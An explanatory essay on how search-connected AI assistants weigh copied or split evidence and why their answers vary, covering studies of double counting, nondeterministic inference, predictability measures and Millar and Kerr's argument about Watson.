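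Many sources are only partly independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire service would give him a little more evidence than this, but less than two independent ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls treating such overlapping reports as independent "correlation neglect" and cites several experiments that found it in people.

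In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly what a Bayesian reasoner should conclude in such cases and compared the results with current models' answers. Each of their 2,976 problems had two sources with three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, but the researchers varied the correlation between the errors in reports from the same source, where 0 meant the reports were independent and 1 meant they were copies. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, the probability they produce when starting from even odds, and the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

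| Correlation | Correct weight | Resulting probability | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 2.9 |

Haiku gave three copies almost the weight of three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the initial probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly, but they ran with some step-by-step reasoning and the other two models ran without it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the reasoning.

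The researchers also told the models in the prompt how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source, and how strongly their errors were correlated. The two best models could do the calculation with this information, but search results seldom include it, and copying is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the articles in the collection.

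They then gave four models false claims about invented people, either in one report or in three identical reports from different outlets. The models had no other information about these people, so accepting a single report is not clearly a mistake, but it is a mistake to become more confident because of two reprints. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three copies. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

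A note stating that all the reports were reprints of one wire story had no significant effect on the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note, but without it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, even though a reworded story is not an independent source. Metales and colleagues also found that Llama 3.2 accepted fewer claims after ten copies (44%) than after three.

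A single document can count more than once if the system cuts it into pieces. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open-weight models 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, even though the words and their order stayed the same. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by a similar amount. Designers usually choose passage length to improve search, but in these models it also affected how much each source counted.

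Irrelevant text also affects language models, though it would not change a Bayesian reasoner's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 science questions with background text that belonged to other questions. Its average stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%, and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the result may not hold for current models, but it shows how a retriever that returns irrelevant text can do harm even when the text is true.

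### Setting the weights from outside

Designers can't edit an evidence weight inside a language model the way an expert could edit a number in one of MYCIN's rules. The simplest alternative is to tell the model how to weigh the evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping the two sources' track records changed Qwen3.5-27B's answers by only 1 percentage point. Restating the records and other relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised this to 26 points, and adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64. The same changes had almost no effect on how a smaller model from the same family used track records.

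Instructions can also make a good model worse. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule perfectly, so they discarded useful evidence when the reports were independent. In those cases, their probabilities were almost exactly right without the instruction but typically off by about 21 percentage points with it. The rule helped Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies and harmed it when they were independent. A designer would need to know both how the model already weighs reports and where the documents came from to predict whether such an instruction would help.

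Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to disregard repetition weakened its effect, but usually not by enough to restore their original ranking of sources. They then trained a copy of a small Gemma model to give the same answers with repeated tables as the original gave without the repetition. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, removed 79% of the effect of repetition in one comparison and kept about 73% of the original preference for government sources over unnamed ones. The test used the same kind of invented tables as the training, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real web pages.

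A designer can also change the evidence before it reaches the model. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues gave each model only one report from every group of near-copies. This cut the share of copied lies that the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and cut the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. But the copy detector relied on similar wording and missed all 600 articles that language models had rewritten.

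*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights documents explicitly rather than leaving the choice to the language model. When documents disagree on a fact, the system scores each one for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. It gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the documents, and authority (0.312) and recency (0.245) received the highest weights. On 200 factual conflicts, this method picked the source that human judges considered right 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. By contrast, *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how answers treat conflicting evidence, counts all documents equally.

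In *ConflictRAG*, as in Watson, an engineer can read the weights and see which criterion ranked one document above another. But Watson's scorers were separate programs with known functions, while *ConflictRAG* uses a language model to score authority and the other criteria. Another language model call then writes the answer, so the published weights apply only to the choice of source.

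## What it means for an answer to be predictable

A pharmacist asks a search-connected assistant whether a patient can take two drugs together. If the pharmacist calls the assistant predictable, the word could mean any of four things.

Output predictability is how well someone can say beforehand what answer a system will give, for example that it will advise against the combination. Predictability of correctness is how well someone can say beforehand whether the answer will be right, without knowing what it is. An average error rate is the share of wrong answers over many questions. A system is deterministic if the same input, corpus and software always give the same output.

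Even experts conflate the predictability of a system's output with its accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) compiles definitions of terms that a panel of specialists raised. Its entry on predictability gives the central question as "what will the system do?", which is about output, but then describes predictability as more about how accurately the system carries out a task. The entry does distinguish predictability from reliability, because a failure can also be predictable.

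### What an average leaves out

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines accuracy as the probability that a system gives an acceptable response to an input from a given distribution. A hospital that knows a system's accuracy can estimate how many of a thousand answers will be wrong, but not which ones. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, calls this the "8 out of 10 correct" problem. One interviewee compared AI to a "genius junior engineer" whose work always needs checking.

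Accuracy figures for separate groups of questions can help predict a system's errors. In the experiment on political offices by Lewis and colleagues, accuracy was far lower when the leaders and the copy of Wikipedia came from different years. Anyone who knew the date of the copy could have predicted most of the errors without knowing which names the system would give.

A user's impression is a less dependable guide to predictability. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of a text, and to say how predictable the program seemed. Making the program more random worsened people's predictions but did not make it seem less predictable. Explaining its output changed how predictable it seemed but not how well people predicted it. Still, people who found the program more predictable tended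 to predict it better.

### Getting the same answer twice

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which a Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, all of which began with the same 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

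The difference came from other users' requests. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally this changes which token has the highest score. The server would produce the same results again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user sees only one of them.

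Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. Fixing the random number generator would not have been enough, because that removes only the chance involved in picking tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the new calculations took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, and concludes that exact repetition is an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit. Commercial services don't necessarily offer exact repetition. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

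A model's answers can vary and still be correct. Queens is part of New York City, so the model was right whether it gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens or as New York City. A model can also be consistently wrong. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, setting the temperature to 0 makes it give the wrong answer every time.

A deterministic system can also be unpredictable to anyone who does not run it. Rule 30, a program that the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram introduced in 1983, colours the cells of a grid black or white, one row at a time. The first row has a single black cell. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. If the left one is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left one is black, the new cell is black only when both others are white.

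This procedure is simple, and nothing in it is random. The first ten cells down the middle column are black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black and black. Further down, the column looks so irregular that Wolfram's software Mathematica has used Rule 30 to generate random numbers. A person can find the colour of the thousandth cell by working through the rows above it, but that amounts to running the program.

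Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls this property computational irreducibility. Predicting the behaviour of a system that has it takes almost as many steps as the system itself takes, even for someone who has all the information. Rule 30 shows that determinism alone doesn't let anyone know an answer beforehand, though it doesn't show that any particular language model is irreducible. Once someone has asked a question, determinism ensures that the answer will be the same next time, until the corpus or the software changes.

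### A formal definition

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), define unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor with a limited budget can reach:

Q(p, E, F_b) = minimum, over all p̂ in F_b, of the expected value of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

Here i, s and u stand for a question, a system and a user. E is their distribution, meaning which combinations occur and how often. V is the validity of the result, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value that actually occurs is v, and p is the true probability of each value.

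The predictor, p̂, receives the question and details of the system and the user, and gives a probability that the answer will be right. It does not have to predict the answer itself. The predictor can be a person, the system itself (through its stated confidence), or a separate model fitted to past results. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes a model of this last kind.

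S is the loss, a penalty for a bad forecast. A common choice is the Brier loss, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the answer is right, and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it is wrong. The expected Brier loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, so a forecaster can't reduce it by overstating or understating confidence.

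The expected value averages this loss over the questions that come up. F_b is the family of predictors available within a budget b, which can limit computing power, time, data or the number of facts a predictor may use. The minimum selects the best predictor in the family, so a system doesn't count as unpredictable just because one person forecasts it badly.

The budget makes predictability relative to the predictor. Without a limit, the family would include a predictor that runs an exact copy of the system and reads the copy's answer. Every deterministic system, including Rule 30, would then count as perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, points out that some phenomena look unpredictable until a new method finds a pattern in them.

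Zhou and colleagues illustrate the budget with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. One car's success can be forecast just from how winding the road is, and another's just from how foggy the weather is. Forecasting success for two more cars requires both facts. The remaining two fail in patterns that a simple formula using these facts can't capture, so they are unpredictable to anyone limited to such formulas.

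People can be poor predictors of whether an AI system will succeed. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which ordinary people made such forecasts. Their average Brier loss was about 0.25, the same as for someone who always says "50%", compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. The participants judged the system as if it were a person, and lost confidence in it after a single mistake on a question they found easy.

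### Two systems that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose two systems answer questions about drugs, and a fifth of the questions are about drugs approved this year. System A gets all of those wrong and everything else right. System B has a 20% chance of getting each question wrong, whatever the drug. Both are right 80% of the time.

A predictor given each drug's approval date can forecast 0 for system A on the new drugs and 1 on the others. Every forecast is correct, so the Brier loss is 0.

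For system B, the approval date is no help. The best forecast is 0.8 for every question. It costs (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, on the 80% of answers that are right, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, on the 20% that are wrong:

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

Other forecasts do worse. Always forecasting 1 gives an average loss of 0.20, and always forecasting 0.5 gives 0.25.

The table adds two predictors that have less information. One uses only the fact that each system is right 80% of the time, and the other has a list of new drugs that covers half of the questions about new drugs.

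| What the predictor knows | Lowest loss for system A | Lowest loss for system B |
|---|---|---|
| The overall accuracy | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Half of the new drugs | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Every approval date | 0 | 0.16 |

The two systems are equally unpredictable to a patient who has no idea when a drug was approved. System A becomes more predictable than system B only as the predictor learns more. System A's errors involve only epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove, while system B's involve only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance.

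Making system B deterministic would not necessarily help the predictor. Each question would then have a fixed answer, but if the errors still followed no pattern the predictor could detect, its loss on new questions would remain 0.16.

Asking each question several times can distinguish the two systems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that accuracy cannot distinguish an AI agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successes, and score its consistency as (2 × share − 1)². System A would score 1 on every question, because it always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. System B would score (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. But a high consistency score does not identify the questions a system gets wrong. To predict System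 A's errors, a user has to discover that they concern new drugs.

### The validity envelope

A user who has discovered this can rely on system A for older drugs and look up the new ones elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues use the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which someone can predict valid results. Formally, it is the largest part of the distribution in which average validity is at least ω (omega) and the predictor's loss is at most σ (sigma). The user chooses both limits.

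If a hospital requires every answer to be right, it sets ω to 1. For a predictor that has the approval dates, system A's envelope then contains all the questions about older drugs, which are 80% of the total. System B has no envelope at this level, because no way of choosing questions beforehand raises its accuracy above 80%. The hospital would have to check every answer from system B, even though 80% of them are right.

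The definition has a weakness when ω is below 1, because it sets a floor for the average and not for each question. With ω at 0.95, the envelope of system A could include 80 questions about older drugs and four about new ones. The average would still be just over 95%, even though the predictor correctly forecasts that all four answers about new drugs will be wrong. Zhou and colleagues also describe a simpler rule that avoids this, in which the user sets a minimum probability and rejects every question whose forecast falls below it.

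An envelope can also go out of date. If the maintainers of system A add last year's approvals to its corpus each January, a drug approved in March stays outside the envelope until the following January. A user who doesn't know about the update will reject good answers, and one who wrongly assumes it has happened will accept bad ones.

### Wrong, surprising and uncertain answers

A system that is always wrong has an unpredictability of 0, because a predictor can forecast failure every time. Such a system is useful for yes-or-no questions, because the user can reverse its answers. It is much less useful for sending customer complaints to one of five departments, an example from Zhou and colleagues, because knowing that the answer is wrong still leaves four possible departments.

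A predictor can therefore have a low loss even when the system it predicts is bad. Suppose a program sends every complaint to the fourth department, which is right 15% of the time. A predictor that uses only this figure can reach a loss of about 0.13, lower than the 0.16 for system B, which is right far more often. Zhou and colleagues therefore weigh predictability against average validity. The envelope does this through ω, so an always-wrong system has no envelope for any ω above 0.

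The complaints program also shows that a simple system's errors can be hard to predict even when its outputs are easy to predict. Everyone knows what the program will do, but predicting when it will be right requires working out which complaints belong in the fourth department, which is most of the original task.

An answer can be correct even though no expert expected it. Suppose an assistant suggests a rare disease that none of five specialists had considered, and tests confirm it. The specialists could not have predicted the output, but if the assistant had been right in 98 of the last 100 similar cases, they had good reason to expect a correct answer. Output predictability would be a drawback here, because an assistant that only named diseases the specialists expected would have missed this one.

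In such cases, it also matters when the prediction is made. Zhou and colleagues distinguish predictors that work before the system runs from those that also see its output. Seeing the output usually makes the task easier, since a specialist can order a test for the disease that the assistant names. But it can also mislead a specialist, who may dismiss a correct answer because it is surprising.

Watson's "Toronto" answer was unexpected and wrong, but Watson's low confidence in it was a warning. Watson calculated that confidence while answering, so nobody could have used it to decide in advance which clues to keep from Watson. The reliability of such warnings depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

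### When the content of the answer matters

One objection to this approach is that predicting whether an answer will be correct is not enough when people need to know what a system will say. Two wrong answers can have very different consequences. An assistant that recommends an unnecessary blood test and one that recommends ten times the safe dose would both receive a validity of 0. Some questions also have several acceptable answers, or none that everyone accepts.

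Zhou and colleagues reply that validity can stand for any measurable result, including safety, fairness or cost. A hospital could set V to 1 when an answer recommends no dose above the legal maximum and to 0 otherwise. The formula would then measure how well someone can predict a dangerous dose. They also argue that predicting everything a system does is harder and often unnecessary. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, but not every turn it will make.

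This reply works for harms that someone has thought of in advance, much as the legal test of foreseeability concerns kinds of harm rather than exact events. A measure of excessive doses would miss an assistant that tells a patient to stop taking another drug. Rare disasters are also a problem, because the formula averages over all questions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

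The reply is weakest where several answers are acceptable but lead to different actions. If surgery and medication are both reasonable treatments, a hospital that can predict only that the assistant's advice will be sound still doesn't know whether to book an operating theatre. It needs output predictability, so that it can predict which treatment the assistant will recommend.

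## Why designers cannot foresee every answer

In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, and Ian Kerr, a law professor, argue that the designers of systems like Watson can't tell a hospital which treatment the system will recommend, because these systems are "unpredictable by design". They use this claim to ask when experts should hand decisions over to such systems and who is liable if they do. They wrote the first version of the paper for the We Robot conference in Miami in 2012, the year after Watson's match.

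### Millar and Kerr's argument

Millar and Kerr start their argument with Watson's inputs, which they describe as, in principle, everything on the internet. The internet changes constantly as millions of people add things that nobody can predict. They also expect medical versions of Watson to read health records, which keep growing too. The American health company Kaiser Permanente reported at least three terabytes of new data a day.

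Their next premise is that Watson's code works on so much changing data that it produces results "no programmer can fully anticipate", even though programmers can read every line of it. Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that no programmer could predict the outputs "with any degree of accuracy", least of all in the time available.

Millar and Kerr conclude that the code underdetermines Watson's behaviour, meaning that the rules in the program are not enough to explain what Watson does. They compare this to human expertise. The sociologist Harry Collins observed that scientists often fail to reproduce an experiment from the published method alone. They have to work alongside someone who has done it to gain tacit knowledge, the ability to do something without being able to state the rules for it. Millar and Kerr suggest that a weak form of tacit knowledge accounts for the success that Watson's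 code cannot explain.

Finally, Millar and Kerr argue that unpredictability is "a feature and not a bug" in systems like Watson. Watson can draw meaningful information from a changing mass of data in ways its designers largely can't predict, which they say gives it an advantage over human competitors. A robot that welds car parts, by contrast, is well designed if it never surprises its programmers.

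### What determined Watson's answers

The Watson that played *Jeopardy!* searched only stored text during play. Ferrucci and colleagues explain that IBM's team built this vast corpus before the match. A program found web pages related to a set of starting documents, cut them into short pieces, scored each piece and added the most informative ones. The designers had not seen the clue that Watson answered with "Toronto", but nobody was editing the corpus at the time, so a changing internet can't explain that answer.

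The premise fits current assistants with live search much better. A designer who tests one on Monday can't know which pages will exist on Friday or which ones the search engine will return.

Millar and Kerr are right that no programmer could fully anticipate Watson's answers. A single question could produce about a million numbers, and Watson had about three seconds to turn them into an answer. But anyone could guess Watson's answer to an easy clue, so the stronger claim, that nobody could predict its outputs with any accuracy, is false. IBM's team also planned around how often Watson would be right, aiming for it to answer about 70% of the questions and get more than 80% of those right. The engineers could correct for a kind of mistake, such as naming a city when the clue asks for a country, without knowing which future clues would cause it.

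Whether the code determines the system's answer depends on whether "code" includes the learned weights and the corpus. The hand-written program alone does not determine the answer, because different weights can put a different name first, as the example of Nixon and Ford showed. But the weights and the corpus are also parts of the system, and together with the program and the clue they determine the answer, apart from any random steps.

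Millar and Kerr infer that code underdetermines its output from the fact that programmers can't predict that output, but this doesn't follow. Rule 30 shows that code can fully determine an output that people can find only by running the code. The comparison with tacit knowledge is also limited, because a scientist can't copy tacit knowledge into a file for a colleague, whereas IBM could copy Watson's weights exactly.

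They argue more convincingly in a footnote that a wrong answer may not come from a bug. The algorithms may be working well overall, and programmers may not want to change them for fear of causing other mistakes, so they might have to train the error out instead. For example, Watson gave category names little weight, which helped on many clues but contributed to its "Toronto" answer.

A system can be predictably reliable even when its designers cannot foresee its individual answers. The designers of Watson, IBM's Jeopardy! system, could not write answers in advance to clues they had never read. Watson's unforeseen answers helped it only because most of them were right. In nearly 2,000 past Jeopardy! games that Ferrucci and colleagues analysed, winners typically got 85 to 95% of their answers right. Someone who already knows the correct answer can usually predict what such a player will say,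 so a better system is less surprising to people who know the subject.

Unpredictable reliability, however, gives a system no advantage. Millar and Kerr's own definition of an expert robot requires strong evidence that it consistently does better than the average human expert. A hospital could have that evidence only if the robot's success rate were fairly predictable.

### Asking the same question again

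Millar and Kerr's argument mainly concerns questions designers have never tested. Current assistants can also give a different answer to a question designers tested an hour ago.

In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that called for a list, such as recommended board games (*Ask Again*, 2026). Using the public websites, they put each question to each assistant 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, which gave 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question from the same assistant and country put different items first 32% of the time. In about four in ten of these cases, each list still included the item that the other put first.

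The assistants could also answer consistently and still differ from each other. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time. Perplexity never mentioned it and named three other sports, the same ones in every answer.

A designer can't easily tell from a question how stable its answers will be. Differences between individual questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, assistant and country together accounted for less than 5%. All the recorded features of a question, including its language, length and subjectivity, together explained only about a fifth of the differences between questions. Objective questions had more stable answers than subjective ones, but beyond that, the practical way to learn how stable a question's answers are is to ask it many times. Eight runs almost always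 identified the item that most often came first when it had a clear lead, but only about half the time when two items were close.

The sources that assistants cite vary even more. Researchers often measure the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of sources they share by the number that appear in either. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), the overlap in cited websites between repeated runs was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.4 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), a system that writes long research reports answered the same query ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses, and the median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01. Comparing web addresses is stricter than comparing websites, because two pages on the same website count as different sources.

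An AI system can draw on different sources and still give a similar answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines Reddit Answers, which uses posts on the discussion site Reddit to answer questions. When a query was repeated, the system returned either the same evidence or substantially different evidence, with little in between. The median overlap in evidence was 0.60. The wording of the answers had a median similarity of 0.91 on a different scale, compared with 0.33 for answers to unrelated questions.

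### Random choices

The first cause of this variation is sampling, the random choice of each token. A model that writes its own search queries samples those too, so chance can affect which texts it retrieves as well as how it words the answer.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a working system that answers questions about software products from their documentation. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times, with the same model, documents and settings. On average, a run retrieved the page containing the answer for 61.5% of the questions. The system retrieved the right page in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions, in only some runs for 18.5%, and in none for 30.6%.

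If the system had the same 61.5% chance of finding the page for every question, independently on each run, it would find the page in all ten runs for fewer than 1% of questions. It actually did so for 50.9%, so most of the failures were concentrated in particular questions. From ten runs, a designer can tell roughly which of the tested questions these are, but not which new questions the system will fail on.

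Gupta and colleagues also compared every pair of answers to the same question. About a quarter of the pairs, 8,092 out of 33,255, did not convey the same answer. In 44% of these, the two runs first diverged in their searches, most often in the number of searches in the first round. For a question about usage reports in one product, for example, one run began with four searches and another with three. In 18% of the pairs, the runs differed only in the final text, and 185 of those pairs contained directly contradictory claims.

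A designer can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to 0 or by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the serving program SGLang that accepts a seed with each request, so the same seed and input give the same answer even at a higher temperature. Neither method makes the answer more likely to be right or shows the user when another answer was almost as probable.

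A designer could also stop the model from planning its own searches. Gupta and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one that searches once and then answers. Another language model graded the answers, and nobody checked its grades against human ones.

| | One search | Searches planned by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right page found | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Correctness of claims | 82.8% | 80.9% |
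| Support for claims in the documents | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| Completeness of answers | 74.4% | 97.0% |

The simpler system's answers were much less complete, but the documents supported more of what it wrote. Its fixed search should also make its answers more repeatable, although Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested whether constraining searches has this effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent's steps matter even when the result is the same, because auditors find it harder to check compliance with rules if the steps change each time.

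### Rounding on a busy server

Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make a model's answers repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab found that rounding can still change an answer, because the rounding depends on how a server groups its additions.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a rounding difference changing a model's next word. In one run at temperature 0, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and continued with "know". In another run at temperature 0 with the same preceding text, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and continued with "have". According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding has a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

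One changed word can alter everything a model writes after it, which matters most for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On problems from a mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. This variation disappeared when the researchers stored and processed numbers with 32 bits instead of 16.

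The effect is usually smaller. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only how busy a server was, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that 70% of such changes occurred in the tenth of questions where the model had come closest to choosing another token. Long answers were also more likely to change, and length predicted the changes almost as well as this closeness did. A designer can therefore identify many of the answers at risk, even without knowing what they will change to.

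Designers who run their own servers can remove most of this variation, but doing so slows the system. On shared servers, it can also slow other requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that required determinism forced the whole batch to use slower calculations, and the server's output fell by 56%.

This slowdown has since shrunk. In Xin and colleagues' tests of two larger models, the deterministic modes of SGLang and another serving program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast calculations and holds constant only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch.

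A deterministic mode may also leave some variation. Servers split long prompts into pieces and reuse earlier calculations, and both can change the order of additions. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four configurations of the two programs' deterministic modes in *Vosti*. Three gave identical results in every test on a Llama model, but all four gave varying results in some tests on a Gemma model. The variation was in the numbers computed for each token, which doesn't always change the text. Qin and colleagues then built a system with a computer-checked proof that such differences can't occur, under stated assumptions about the hardware and software. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but was slower than the standard settings.

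### Rewording and reordering

A deterministic system can still give a different answer when a user changes a word in the question. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which the model decides whether to search. One of their questions is "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri (1996 Film)?" An informal version uses the phrase "the kid of the director behind the 1996 flick Mukhyamantri", and other versions contain spelling or grammar errors.

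A Qwen model changed its decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases when people reworded the questions. On one set of multi-step questions, a related model's accuracy fell from 63.4% with the original wording to 50.6% with misspellings. The larger of the two models that Jang and colleagues tested was generally more accurate but not more consistent. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports a similar pattern with paraphrases that a program generated to expose errors. For many questions that models had answered correctly, even larger models failed on at least one of several paraphrases.

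Some answers might have changed without any rewording. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that, for two of three commercial models, changing the order of multiple-choice options altered the answer about as often as repeating the identical question. Researchers therefore need to repeat the original question as a control before attributing a change to new wording or order.

A designer could easily correct spelling before the search, but cannot list every way people will phrase a question. Testing several versions of each question gives a better estimate of how the system will behave, but requires several times as many tests.

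The order of the retrieved passages is easier to control. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models five passages, one of which contained the correct answer. Five passages can appear in 120 orders. The models' answers varied substantially with the order, even when the passage with the correct answer always came first.

Changing the order of passages can change individual answers while average accuracy stays the same. This could reconcile the earlier result with *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), which found that a random order gave the same average accuracy as more careful arrangements. Suppose a system answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly with each of two orders, but ten of the correct answers are to different questions. At least 20 answers have then changed. For average accuracy, the choice of passages matters more than their order. On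 more than 60% of the test questions in the 2025 study, the retriever returned passages that made the answers worse.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) describes a test of 18 models that also runs the original order six times to separate the effect of order from chance. A designer can easily make the order repeatable by always sorting the same passages in the same way. But this picks one of the 120 orders, and that order may not give the right answer.

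*Stable-RAG* trains the model to give the same answer whatever the order of the retrieved documents. For each training question, the researchers ran the model on all 120 orders, grouped the internal results and trained the model to prefer correct answers. Average accuracy across three sets of questions rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for a small Llama model and from 48.1% to 50.3% for a small Qwen model. The method requires a lot of computing before the system goes into use, and a designer who rents a closed model may not be able to retrain it.

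### Changes to the corpus and the model

Some answers should change when the corpus changes, as they did when Lewis and colleagues gave their system a newer copy of Wikipedia. A designer can prevent such changes by freezing the corpus, as IBM did for Watson's match, but the answers then go out of date.

When a system searches the web live, its designer controls neither the web nor the search engine's index. Few recent studies measure the effect of changes to the web or the index alone, because researchers who study repeated answers usually try to exclude it. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compares sources only between answers collected within 24 hours of each other. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected each set of 50 answers within minutes and found that answers further apart in time were no less similar. Changes to the web therefore can't explain the differences they found, but their study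 doesn't show how much the answers would change over several months.

A company that provides a model can also replace it without telling the people who build on it. The new model may weigh evidence very differently, just as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol differed in how they weighed sources' track records. Users cannot reliably detect such a change from a few answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not separate the effects of retrieval, text generation and the companies' own experiments. Some of their sets of answers came with more than one model label, but this had no consistent effect on how similar the answers were.

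A provider can also alter answers without replacing the model. *Exact on Paper* compares several methods of making a server faster. The two fastest settings, which store some numbers in eight bits, produced text 1.66 and 1.77 times as fast as the standard settings but doubled the rate at which graded answers changed. A provider could adopt one of them under the same model name, and a designer who had tested the service earlier might not notice the change.

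Designers who run an open-weight model can keep the same parameters, software and hardware for as long as they like, but they have to pay for their own servers and miss any improvements in later models. Designers who rent a model depend on the provider to keep old versions available. If the provider does not, they can only repeat their tests regularly.

### Planted text

People also write or change web pages to influence what assistants answer. Businesses edit their pages so that assistants will mention them more often or higher on a list, which is called generative engine optimization. Other people may plant false claims.

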